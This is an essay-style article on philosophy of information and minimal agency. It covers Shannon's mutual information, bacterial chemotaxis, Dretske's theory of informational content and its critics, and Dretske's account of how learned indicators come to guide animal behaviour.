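# Gathering and using information as a mark of agency: Dretske, Wheeler and the physics of information-using systems

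## What it means for a physical system to use information

In philosophy and physics, a system uses information when its behaviour depends on a state that is correlated with its surroundings, and when the correlation helps to explain the behaviour. The second condition matters because correlation alone is common. Sunlight bleaches the exposed face of a rock, so a geologist could work out from the rock which way up it has been lying. Sugar in pond water binds to receptor molecules on the surface of a bacterium, so a chemist could work out from the receptors roughly how much sugar is nearby. But only the bacterium seems to use the information itself. Philosophers and physicists have tried to establish whether this difference is real and what it consists of physically.

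The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating a few long filaments called flagella. According to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*, when all the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and drive the cell forward, which biologists call a run. If any flagellum turns clockwise, it leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles into a random new heading. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that runs last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second. With nothing to bias it, this movement would be a random walk. An attractant such as sugar biases it by binding to the receptors, which inhibits an enzyme inside the cell. This lowers the level of a protein that sets off tumbling, so the cell keeps going in the same direction.

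The cell can steer towards sugar without registering where the sugar is, by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. This requires a short memory, which is held in methyl groups that enzymes attach to the receptors and remove. One set of states inside the cell is therefore correlated with the present concentration, another with the recent one, and the balance between them with whether the cell is heading towards more sugar or less. This steering is called chemotaxis, and it is about the simplest behaviour that people find natural to describe as an organism using information.

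### Subsystems, signals and channels

A physical subsystem is any part of the world that someone marks off from the rest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, begin by dividing the world into a system and its environment, and they intend this division to apply to a rock or a hurricane as well as to a cell. Two subsystems are correlated, in the broad sense used here, when knowing the state of one changes the probabilities of the states of the other. Correlation is a feature of many cases taken together. One rock on one afternoon has a state, and so does the field it lies in, but probabilities that could link those states require many rocks and fields, or the same pair on many occasions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert remark that correlations generally build up whenever physical systems come into contact.

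A signal is a state or event in one subsystem, considered for its correlation with some condition in another, the source. The channel is the physical link between them. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe a channel as a medium that receives an input and produces each possible output with a probability that depends on the input. They treat those probabilities as a physical property of the medium. MacKay's examples in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* include a telephone line between two modems, cell division, in which the daughter cells' DNA contains information from the parent, and a disk drive, where the output appears in the same place as the input at a later time. A channel doesn't need a builder or anyone waiting to receive its output, so the water between a lump of sugar and a bacterium's receptors also counts as one.

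### Measuring a correlation in bits

The usual measure of how strongly two things are correlated is mutual information, which comes from the work of the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin with two heads has none, and in general the entropy is close to the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser would need to find out the value. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has learned the value of a second variable Y. The mutual information is the difference:

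I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Take a crude sensor that reads "warm" or "cold". Suppose the water around it is warm half the time and cold half the time, and that the sensor is right on 90% of occasions whichever it is. Four combinations are possible, with these probabilities:

| | Sensor reads "warm" | Sensor reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|
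| Water is warm | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Water is cold | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before anyone looks at the sensor, the uncertainty about the water is exactly one bit. After a reading, the odds are nine to one in favour of what the sensor shows, and the uncertainty that remains is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The sensor therefore carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits, about the water. This is less than people tend to expect from a sensor that is right nine times in ten, because nobody can tell from the readings which tenth are wrong. Recording the true state of the water on a thousand occasions takes about a thousand bits, and someone who already had the thousand readings would still need about 469 bits to correct them. A perfect sensor would carry one bit, and a sensor that was right half the time would carry none.

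The figure also depends on how often the water is warm. If the same sensor, still right 90% of the time, is put in water that is warm on only one occasion in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.21 bits by the formula that Latham and Roudi give for such a channel. Most of the sensor's "cold" readings now match what one would have guessed anyway, and a "warm" reading is as likely to be wrong as right. Since nothing inside the sensor has changed, the mutual information must be a property of the sensor and the water together, under a given set of odds.

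This measure is also symmetric. The sensor and the water each carry 0.53 bits about the other, because the table gives the same result whether one works along the rows or down the columns. In the opening examples, likewise, the sugar carries as much information about the bacterium's receptors as the receptors carry about the sugar, yet nobody would say that the sugar uses it. Something other than this measure must therefore distinguish a user of information from its surroundings.

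Mutual information also doesn't capture what a signal means. If the labels in the table are swapped so that the sensor is wrong 90% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows the labels are reversed can learn just as much from the readings. But the swap could be fatal for an organism that responds in a fixed way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects where food is and then swims away from it. It could be as well correlated with its food as its healthy relatives are. Shannon (1948) grants in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that messages often have meaning, but he calls meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one point a message selected at another.

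Using a signal does not increase the mutual information between a system and the signal's source, so use cannot be identified by an increase in that quantity. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that a variable that depends on the source only through the signal cannot carry more information about the source than the signal does. The bacterium steers with the motors that turn its flagella. If sugar affects these motors only through the receptors and what follows from them, the motors carry at most as many bits about the sugar as the receptors and their stored record do, and probably fewer.

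### Carrying information and using it

Something carries information about a condition when the two are related in such a way that someone could learn the condition from it, even if no one ever does. Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, gives the example of growth rings, which carry information about a tree's age, and traces the idea to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who explained it by what "a suitably placed observer could learn". Adams (2003), in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, notes that radiation from the Big Bang may have carried information about its origin long before anyone could detect it, and that fingerprints on a gun may carry information about who fired it before the police arrive. In this sense, nearly everything carries information, including the bleached rock.

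Using information takes more than carrying it. The system's behaviour has to depend on the state that carries the information, and the fact that the state carries it has to help explain why the system behaves as it does. The bacterium looks like a good candidate. Its tumbling depends on its receptors, and it is hard to explain satisfactorily why a cell is built so that rising attractant suppresses tumbling without mentioning that the state of the receptors varies with the concentration of food.

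Other cases are harder to classify. In the 1780s James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine ran too fast, the arms swung outwards and closed the steam valve through a linkage; when it ran too slowly, they dropped and opened it. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, present the governor as an example of information in the service of control. The height of the arms is correlated with the speed of the engine, and the valve depends on the height of the arms. A sceptic could answer that the linkage simply pushes the valve, and that the correlation adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. A defender could reply that Watt put the linkage there only because of the correlation. Both remarks seem true, and which of them settles whether the governor uses information depends on what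 it takes for information to help explain behaviour. On some accounts, that depends on how the system came to be arranged as it is; on others, it depends on what would happen to the system if the correlation were destroyed.

### Agents, and a test that does not assume them

The question of use matters partly because it is connected with agency. An agent, in the thin sense, is something that acts on its surroundings. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin looks for a similarly basic notion, minimal agency, which distinguishes agents from non-agents without reference to the planning, emotions or reflection on motives that mark human agency. The thin definition depends on what counts as acting. A boulder that rolls downhill flattens the grass, but nobody would call it an agent. One proposal is that the use of information distinguishes acting from merely having effects.

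The answer matters in practice to biologists, who often explain what an organism does by its capacity to respond to changes in a goal-driven way, including when the organism is a bacterium or plant and has no nervous system. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether this kind of agency is real or a useful fiction. If it is real, a biologist should be able to point to some difference in the organism without first having decided that it is an agent.

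Philosophers worry that explaining minds in terms of information may be circular. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) asked why persons give meaning to the signals they process while television sets do not. He argued that starting from a world already full of minds that interpret things makes information easier to analyse, but leaves the analysis unable to explain how anything comes to be an interpreter. Winning and Bechtel summarise a 1980 argument by the philosopher John Searle that a message or a state of a computer is about something only because creatures with minds take it to be. If Searle is right, an account of minds cannot start from meaningful information, because such information already depends on minds.

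Researchers in economics and statistics commonly specify a system's goal and then count as meaningful any information that helps the system achieve it. For a trader who wants to make money, information about tomorrow's share prices is meaningful. This method works well enough when the goal is clear, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the scientist supplies the goal and therefore the meaning. They want a definition that could be applied without knowing a system's goals, for example to a sample from an alien planet, and they hope it might eventually be used to identify agents automatically from a description of the physics. It is uncertain how far any test can avoid relying on the scientist. Theirs still requires someone to choose the system's boundary, the period over which to follow it and the initial probabilities, though they suggest ways to make those choices that might be objective.

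### Dretske and Wheeler

Dretske treated information as an objective feature of the world that existed before any minds did and that depends on lawful connections between a signal and its source. He tried to explain perception, knowledge and belief in terms of it. In later work he added that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, which let him ask how information could affect what an organism does.

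The physicist John Archibald Wheeler came to information from quantum mechanics. ("Wheeler" alone refers to him, not to Michael Wheeler, the philosopher of cognition.) *Information, Physics, Quantum* (Wheeler 1989) proposes that every physical quantity derives its significance from the answers to yes-or-no questions that observers ask with their apparatus, an idea Wheeler summed up as "it from bit". His account centers on the observer-participant, who operates an observing device and works with others to establish what the results mean.

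Dretske and Wheeler would describe an unexamined fingerprint on a gun differently. Dretske would say it already carries the information about who held the gun, and an investigator only has to extract it. Wheeler would accept that a competent team might establish what happened from the mark, but on his view it contributes to meaning only when somebody has observed it and communicated the observation.

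## Dretske on what information a signal carries

If a fingerprint carries information before anyone examines it, something must determine what that information is. Shannon's theory doesn't, because mutual information is an average over everything that might happen at the source and the receiver. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to get from Shannon's averages to the content of a single signal, meaning what can follow the word "that", as in "that Smith held the gun" or "that the tree is forty years old". Contents can't be averaged. The news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married may have an average size in bits, but they have no average content. A summary of the book appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1983 with twenty commentaries, which include the objection that has caused the theory the most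 difficulty.

### From averages to a single signal

In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske reworks an example from the book. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with a name on it. Each employee is equally likely to be chosen, so the draw generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the memo always names the right person, it carries all 3 bits. If the messenger loses the memo and writes down a name at random, that name carries no information about the draw, even if it happens to be right.

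Now suppose the group has agreed to protect Barbara, who is in poor health, by writing "Herman" whenever she is chosen by lot. An employer who reads "Herman" can't tell which of the two has the job, and since they are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains. A quarter of the memos name Herman, so the average uncertainty left over, called the equivocation, is 0.25 bits, and the memo carries 2.75 bits on average.

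But an employer who reads "Nancy" can apparently tell who was selected, since only Nancy's selection leads to a memo with her name. The average is still 2.75 bits because it covers all the possible memos. In 1981 Dretske concluded that the
 relevant quantity was not this average but the probabilities attached to the particular signal. The later paper is less firm. It compares the memo to a meter that is accurate below 100 and erratic above it, with users who don't know this. Someone who would have trusted a reading of 104 just as readily may not learn much from a reading of 84. Whether the bad readings count against the good ones depends on what one takes the channel to include, and in that paper Dretske says communication theory cannot determine this.

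### The definition

Dretske's definition of informational content has two conditions. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here, s is the thing the information is about, F is a property s might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source.

Because Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, information is always true. Nothing can carry the information that pigs can fly, because they can't. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. A signal can also be correct without carrying information. As Dretske points out in *The Metaphysics of Information*, a stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it even then.

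The requirement that the probability be less than 1 beforehand excludes signals that leave the receiver no better informed. If the employer watched the draw, for example, the memo adds no information. The requirement also excludes necessary truths, such as that 3 is the cube root of 27, because they have no alternatives for a signal to rule out. Dretske restricted the theory to facts that might have been otherwise.

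The definition includes k because the same signal can carry different information for different people. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), gives the example of a message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office. For someone who already knows that John must be at the gym, the office or the bar, the message carries the information that he is at the bar. Relying on prior knowledge looks circular, because the theory goes on to define knowledge in terms of information. Dretske answered that one can apply the definition again to the prior knowledge, and repeat this until no prior knowledge is left. Scarantino observes that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail.

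There must also be a lawful connection behind the probabilities. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading depends on that room's temperature and not on the other's. For the same reason, a signal can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if all the spheres around happen to be plastic. Beliefs are selective in this way too, and Dretske took this as a sign that thought might be built from a physical relation. But information is less selective than belief. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, while a person can believe the first without believing the second.

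As with the tree rings, the connection holds whether or not anyone knows of it, so information is objective for Dretske and would exist even in a world without life. People couldn't change what smoke indicates by agreement, as they could change what the word "smoke" means. The reference to k doesn't obviously make information subjective. Scarantino quotes Dretske's later remark that weight isn't subjective just because a person's weight is different on the moon.

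### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske's main argument for such a strict standard rests on what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. He argues that information could not flow without this principle.

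Suppose one lowers the standard to 0.95. Let C make B 95% probable, let B make A 95% probable whether or not C is present, and let A never happen without B. Then

P(A | C) = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90,

which is below the standard. Each link passes the information on, and yet it fails to arrive. After ten such links the probability is about 0.60. A standard of 0.99 fails in the same way, since two links leave about 0.98. If A sometimes happens without B the loss may be smaller, but only a probability of 1 guarantees that there will be none.

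Dretske gives two other arguments against a standard below 1. First, with a standard of 0.9, a signal might make it 91% probable that s is F and 91% probable that s is G, and so carry both pieces of information without carrying the information that s is both. Second, any standard below 1 seems to separate information from knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents of the bag that the ball is red, so there seems to be no reason to suppose that anyone has the information that it is. This second argument will persuade only readers who already think that having the information should be enough to know.

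### Belief caused by information

Dretske defines perceptual knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. To show how information can cause something, he describes a friend who has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. The pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived. If the pattern causes the listener to believe this, then the information causes the belief, and the listener knows that the friend has arrived. The listener doesn't know this if any knock would have produced the same belief and someone else might have been knocking. The knocks may also frighten away a fly, but any equally loud knocks would have done that, so the information doesn't help explain why the fly left.

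This partly explains what it is to use information, because it identifies the physical property that has to do the causing. But it doesn't show that the fact that the pattern carries information contributes anything beyond the pattern itself, a problem Dretske took up in later work.

On this account, a frog or a dog can know things without being able to give reasons for them. The account also avoids a puzzle raised by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which someone has excellent evidence for a falsehood and infers from that falsehood something that happens to be true. Such a person has a justified true belief but, intuitively, no knowledge. The account avoids this puzzle because a signal cannot carry false information, even though evidence can support a falsehood. Similarly, someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets cannot know that it will lose, because the probability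 of losing is slightly less than 1.

Forming a belief from a signal requires discarding most of the information the signal carries. Dretske contrasts two ways of communicating that a cup has coffee in it. The spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries this information in digital form, meaning that it carries nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and the shape of the cup.

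Dretske argues that sensory experience is analog in this sense and belief is digital. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28. Recognising an apple as an apple means extracting that one piece of information and discarding information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it. A computer that recognises the letter A must likewise treat the size and slant of each example as noise, because it would recognise nothing if it passed on everything it received. Voltmeters and radios also carry information, but Dretske thinks minds differ from them in how they encode and use it.

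### Whether anything reaches probability 1

The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that Dretske's definition applied to almost nothing outside idealised examples. In *Probability and information* (1983), he considers the suggestion that the click of a Geiger counter carries the information that a particle has been emitted. Real counters miss some particles and sometimes click without one. The misses don't affect what a click carries, but the false clicks mean that, on Dretske's definition, no click carries that information. Yet it would be absurd to say that the physicist got no information from the experiment. The same problem probably applies to the bacterium steering towards sugar, because sugar molecules reach its receptors by random motion, so no pattern of binding quite guarantees that the concentration is rising.

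Dretske's answer is that anyone who calculates what information an instrument carries holds certain things fixed, such as the stiffness of a voltmeter's spring. He calls these channel conditions, and their possible failures don't enter the calculation. If they did, nothing would ever carry information, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if molecules counted as contents. He admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what one holds fixed, and thinks that our talk of knowledge contains the same element.

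I find it hard to see where he would draw the line.

According to Dretske, nobody can know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come in if it might have been his twin Johnny, even though Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. So Dretske's reason for disregarding the possibility of a broken spring can't be that it is unlikely.

The reply also works better for breakdowns than for ordinary noise. Dretske says that an attendant who reads a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answers that physicists have long accepted that even instruments that are working properly have small errors, whose causes nobody can identify and remove. One could say instead that the gauge carries only the information that the pressure lies within a certain range. But that restores a probability of 1 only if the errors have a maximum size, and the bell curve that scientists commonly use for them has none. Scarantino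 mentions children who ring a doorbell and run away. Because of such pranks, the ringing doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, even when the wiring works. Dretske could say that the ringing carries only the information that someone pressed the button, but people go to the door to meet a visitor.

Laws of nature may not provide the certainty Dretske requires either. Rogers (2007), in *Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?*, argues that the laws of everyday objects are approximations. Ohm's law, for example, says that current is proportional to voltage, but no material on earth obeys it exactly. The laws of classical particles are exact, but only a completely isolated system follows them without disturbance. In such a system one state fixes all the others, and Rogers thinks this leaves no alternatives for information to rule out. That conclusion doesn't seem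 to follow, because physicists also assign probabilities to the possible states of isolated systems, but Rogers is still right about everyday laws. Dretske later asked only that some condition, "lawful or otherwise", explain why a correlation persists, but he still wanted the correlation to be perfect.

It is also unclear what kind of probability the definition needs. Dretske assumed an objective kind without arguing for it, and referred readers to the philosopher Barry Loewer's 1983 commentary, which argues that no existing theory of probability is suitable.

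### Error and the learning period

If information is always true, a theory that builds beliefs out of it has to explain how beliefs can be false. Dretske begins with maps, where a patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. The patch still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in a desert. Nobody assigns such a role to structures in the brain, so he proposes that they acquire one through learning. A child sees birds and other things, and is corrected, until some internal structure responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on that structure means "bird". When the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure occurs without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief.

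This makes a great deal depend on what happened during training. Dretske considers a child who is learning what water is from samples that all contain oxygen. He argues that the child hasn't learned the concept of oxygen, because one can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen and don't produce the response. But the same test raises a problem in the bird example. If an airplane would have produced the response even during the lessons, then by this standard the child had become sensitive to birds or airplanes, and calling the airplane a bird is no mistake. If it wouldn't have, something must have changed since, and the theory needs a principled point at which learning stopped and error became possible. Dretske allows that a concept may be refined over time, which makes such a point harder to find. The appeal to learning also doesn't cover structures that an organism is born with.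 Dretske's later appeal to functions allows for error in another way, since a state can fail to perform its function.

### Information with probabilities below 1

Several philosophers have kept the idea that signals carry information about the world but dropped the demand for certainty. There is good evidence that animals don't need certainty. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* describes experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When shocks followed 40% of the tones and never came otherwise, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. At 20%, they learned it almost as well. But when the probability of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, they hardly learned it at all. The tone had to make a shock more likely for the rats to learn the association, but it didn't have to make a shock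 certain or even probable.

These results concern which relations animals can exploit. Stegmann treats that as a separate question from what scientists mean by "information". Dretske could accept all the results and still say that the rats had reason to expect a shock without having the information that one was coming.

Brian Skyrms, in a 2010 book on signals, identified a signal's content with the way it changes probabilities. Scarantino illustrates this with a source that can be in four states, all equally likely until a signal arrives. The change for each state is the base-2 logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one:

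| State of the source | Probability before | Probability after | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | +1.68 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.06 | −2.06 |

For Dretske, this signal doesn't carry the information that the source is in state B. We can say at most that the source is probably in B. For Skyrms, the signal's content is the whole last column. Scarantino thinks a full account also needs the final probabilities. A signal that raises the probability of a disease from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred changes it by more than 6 bits, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy.

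On Scarantino's account, a signal can carry information about something that isn't there. When a vervet monkey gives an eagle alarm and there is no eagle, it is still true that the call makes an eagle more probable. The account keeps information from being false by treating its content as a claim about probabilities, but this doesn't by itself explain how the monkeys can be wrong about the eagle.

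The xerox principle is harder to save. Suppes was content to let information decay along a chain, as it does when people copy things, but an increase in probability may not carry over at all. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives an example. Being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes someone more likely to be well paid, but being a philosopher may not make someone more likely to be well paid. This can happen only when the first thing is also connected to the last by a second route, here through the salaries of philosophers. If each link in a chain depends only on the one before, as in a simple relay, some increase in probability, however small, always carries over. So a weaker version of the principle holds for many of the physical chains that Dretske had in mind.

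In work from 2000 and 2004, Ruth Millikan proposed a different restriction, under which imperfect correlations carry information if they hold for a reason, within a limited region, and are strong enough to have influenced the creatures that relied on them. She later gave this up, partly because the strength of a correlation depends on which cases one counts. Scarantino recounts her example of marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, following the magnetic field north takes them down into water with less oxygen, which suits them, but in the southern hemisphere it would take them up. The correlation between a magnet's pointing north and lower oxygen in that direction therefore depends on whether one counts only the northern bacteria or those in every ocean. Millikan came to think that the relevant cases are those the animal or its species has sampled. On this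 view, natural signs exist only relative to a user, as food and shelter do.

Scarantino draws a similar conclusion about background data, and accepts that his theory gives up two of Dretske's aims, the reduction of knowledge to information and the independence of information from minds. He argues that no theory could achieve everything Dretske wanted, because what a person can learn from a signal varies with the data that person already has. Dretske could reply that a tree's rings, and the regularities of growth that connect them to its age, exist regardless of what data anyone has. Scarantino can accept this, but he denies that they amount to information without at least a possible recipient.

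## Dretske on how information comes to guide behaviour

The example of the friend's knock left open whether information contributes anything beyond the physical signal that carries it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske took up this problem with the example of a man who goes to the kitchen because he thinks there is a beer in the fridge. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe Dretske's worry that once biologists have explained every muscle contraction on the way to the kitchen, as they expect to do, the man's belief seems to have nothing left to explain. Dretske answered that the biologists and the man are explaining different things.

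### Behaviour as a process

A rat can press a lever, or an experimenter can push the rat's paw down on it. The paw may move in the same way both times, but the rat is behaving only if the main cause of the movement is inside the rat. Dretske therefore defines behaviour as the whole process in which an internal state C causes a bodily movement M, rather than as the movement alone. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that ordinary language makes a similar distinction. If someone raises an arm, the arm rises, but an arm can rise without anyone raising it. On Dretske's view, to ask why someone raised an arm is to ask why C caused M.

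Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater came on at that moment. It does not explain why the thermostat controls the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat controls the heater because somebody wired them together, and Dretske calls this the structuring cause.

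Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. A visitor could follow every physical step, from the bending of a metal strip in the thermostat to the current in the door's motor, and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the open door cools the house, or the friend did it as a joke. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

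An event is a structuring cause only relative to a particular effect. As Ludwig notes, the wiring work triggered a change in the thermostat, and it is a structuring cause only of what the thermostat did afterwards.

Dretske proposes that information can explain behaviour as a structuring cause. Perhaps only C's physical properties matter when C triggers M. But C may have become connected to M because of what C indicated, and if so, we can't fully explain why C causes M without mentioning that information.

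### How a bird learns to avoid a butterfly

An indicator, in Dretske's sense, is a state that occurs only when some external condition holds. The connection can be local. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, reports Dretske's example that a ringing doorbell in his neighbourhood indicates a visitor, though it wouldn't in a place where animals often pressed the buttons. An indicator becomes a representation when it has the function of indicating something. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature because an engineer put it there for that purpose.

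Dretske thinks learning can give a state such a function without an engineer. One of his examples is a bird that eats butterflies. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroys look much the same but don't contain it. Suppose first that the bird lives where there are no viceroys and every monarch tastes foul.

Seeing a monarch puts the bird's visual system into a state, C. Nothing else in the area causes C, so C indicates that a monarch is in view. At first C does not keep the bird away, and the bird eats the monarch. The taste is unpleasant, and after one or more such meals C begins to cause a new movement, M, in which the bird turns away.

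The correlation between C and the bad taste helps explain this change. If C had occurred just as often before butterflies that tasted good, the bird would probably have gone on eating them, much as Rescorla's rats hardly learned from a tone that didn't make shocks more likely. Dretske says C has been recruited as a cause of M because of what it indicates. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that condition, and so represents it. He counts such a state as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". He describes beliefs as maps "by means of which we steer", a phrase he borrows from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong.

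Desires have a similar role. A rat in a conditioning box may get food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. An internal state that indicates the light is on then comes to cause the rat to press the lever. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form such a connection between an internal state and a movement when the movement leads to food. The desire and the indicator both help explain why the rat now presses the lever when the light comes on.

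If a viceroy flies into the monarchs' territory, the bird enters state C and turns away from a good meal. C can't be carrying the information that a monarch is present, because there isn't one, but it still has the function of carrying that information. It therefore misrepresents the viceroy, and this is how Dretske makes room for false belief. C acquires its meaning when what it indicates begins to explain what it does. This gives Dretske a less arbitrary answer than his earlier one to the question of when learning ends and error becomes possible.

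Lockery and Stich compared this account with what biologists knew about learning in *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc that withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Different sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon, and they connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. In the experiments they describe, researchers shocked the animal's tail when one of these sensory neurons was active. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another whose activity they hadn't paired with the shock. Learning strengthened an existing connection, whereas an electrician adds a new wire. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference doesn't matter for Dretske's account, which requires only that one indicator gained control because of what it indicated.

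These experiments support only part of Dretske's account. They show how a nervous system can select among indicators. Because the shock came regardless of what the animal did, they don't show how the results of a movement can lead an animal to repeat or avoid it. Lockery and Stich acknowledge that biologists knew much less about that kind of learning.

Dretske's account explains why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them. A biologist could trace every nerve impulse in both birds and find that their connections differ, but would have to know what each bird has eaten to explain why they differ.

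### What the bird's state represents

It is less clear exactly what C represents. The bird's bad experiences were all with foul-tasting monarchs, but its visual system responds in the same way to harmless monarchs and to viceroys. The choice of content determines which of its responses are mistakes:

| If C represents | Foul-tasting monarch | Harmless monarch | Viceroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a foul-tasting monarch | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
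| a monarch | correct | correct | mistaken |
| a monarch or a viceroy | correct | correct | correct |

Dretske answers that C represents whichever of these conditions explains why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich take this to favour the first row, since the foul taste taught the bird to turn away. They think this conflicts with common sense. If a rat only sometimes gets food when it presses a lever during a flash of light, the same reasoning implies that its internal state represents only the flashes during which pressing produces food. It seems more natural to say that the rat has learned about the light. But if C represents everything that triggers it, as in the last row, the bird never makes a mistake.

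The definition of an indicator causes more trouble. If an indicator must occur only when the condition it indicates holds, then C can't indicate foul-tasting monarchs where some monarchs are harmless, or monarchs where there are viceroys. Stich imagines a bird species that lives across a state where viceroys are common at one end, become rarer towards the other, and finally disappear. C indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present at the first end, but it indicates a monarch at the other. There seems to be no principled way to say where the change happens, and so no way to say whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

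A weaker definition would require only that C make the condition more probable, which is how Ganson describes Dretske's account in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*. A bird could then learn to treat C as a sign of foul-tasting butterflies even if C sometimes occurred with harmless ones, which fits the evidence that animals learn from imperfect correlations. But C also makes it more probable that the butterfly is a monarch, and that it is either a monarch or a viceroy, so it remains unclear which of these conditions C represents.

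Perfect correlations also leave open what an internal state has the function of indicating. In Stich's version of the rat experiment, a single switch turns on the light and closes a second switch that connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's internal state then indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich is willing to say that the state doesn't have the function of indicating the switches' supply of electricity, but he has no idea how to choose between the light and the food. Dretske gives no analysis of "function" that would decide between them.

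Another question is why a history of learning should set any standard at all. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, notes that a function concerns what something is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. A male alligator's water dance, for example, is for courtship even if no female responds. Bauer considers the objection that natural selection can't supply such a standard, because the survival of some lineages and not others doesn't show that any of them ought to have survived. A sceptic could say the same about learning. The bird's unpleasant meals caused C to make it turn away, but we need a further argument to show that C is now supposed to occur only when there is something unpleasant to eat.

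These objections damage Dretske's theory of belief more than his claim that information can guide behaviour. Whatever C represents, it came to control the bird's movements because it was correlated with a bad taste. Lockery and Stich similarly think Dretske has found a useful way to explain what animals do, but a poor model of human belief. For example, someone can believe that the stone in a ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes.

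### Thermostats, plants and inherited responses

Dretske turned to agency in "Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (1999). In a passage that Bauer quotes, he says that being able to think and do things is not enough to be an agent: "The thinking must explain the doing." A thermostat's internal state controls the heater because it indicates the temperature. But the indication mattered only because an engineer knew about it and wanted a warm house, so the thoughts that explain what the thermostat does are the engineer's. The same would be true of Watt's governor.

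Dretske uses the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin observes that the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Dretske rejected botanists' claim that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, because it would change colour whether or not it attracted any. The plant does this because of natural selection, not because it has learned to.

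Bauer points out that Dretske elsewhere accepts that natural processes can give things functions. This need not be a contradiction, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't an agent. Dretske could likewise accept that the colour change has the function of attracting pollinators while denying that attracting them is the plant's own purpose.

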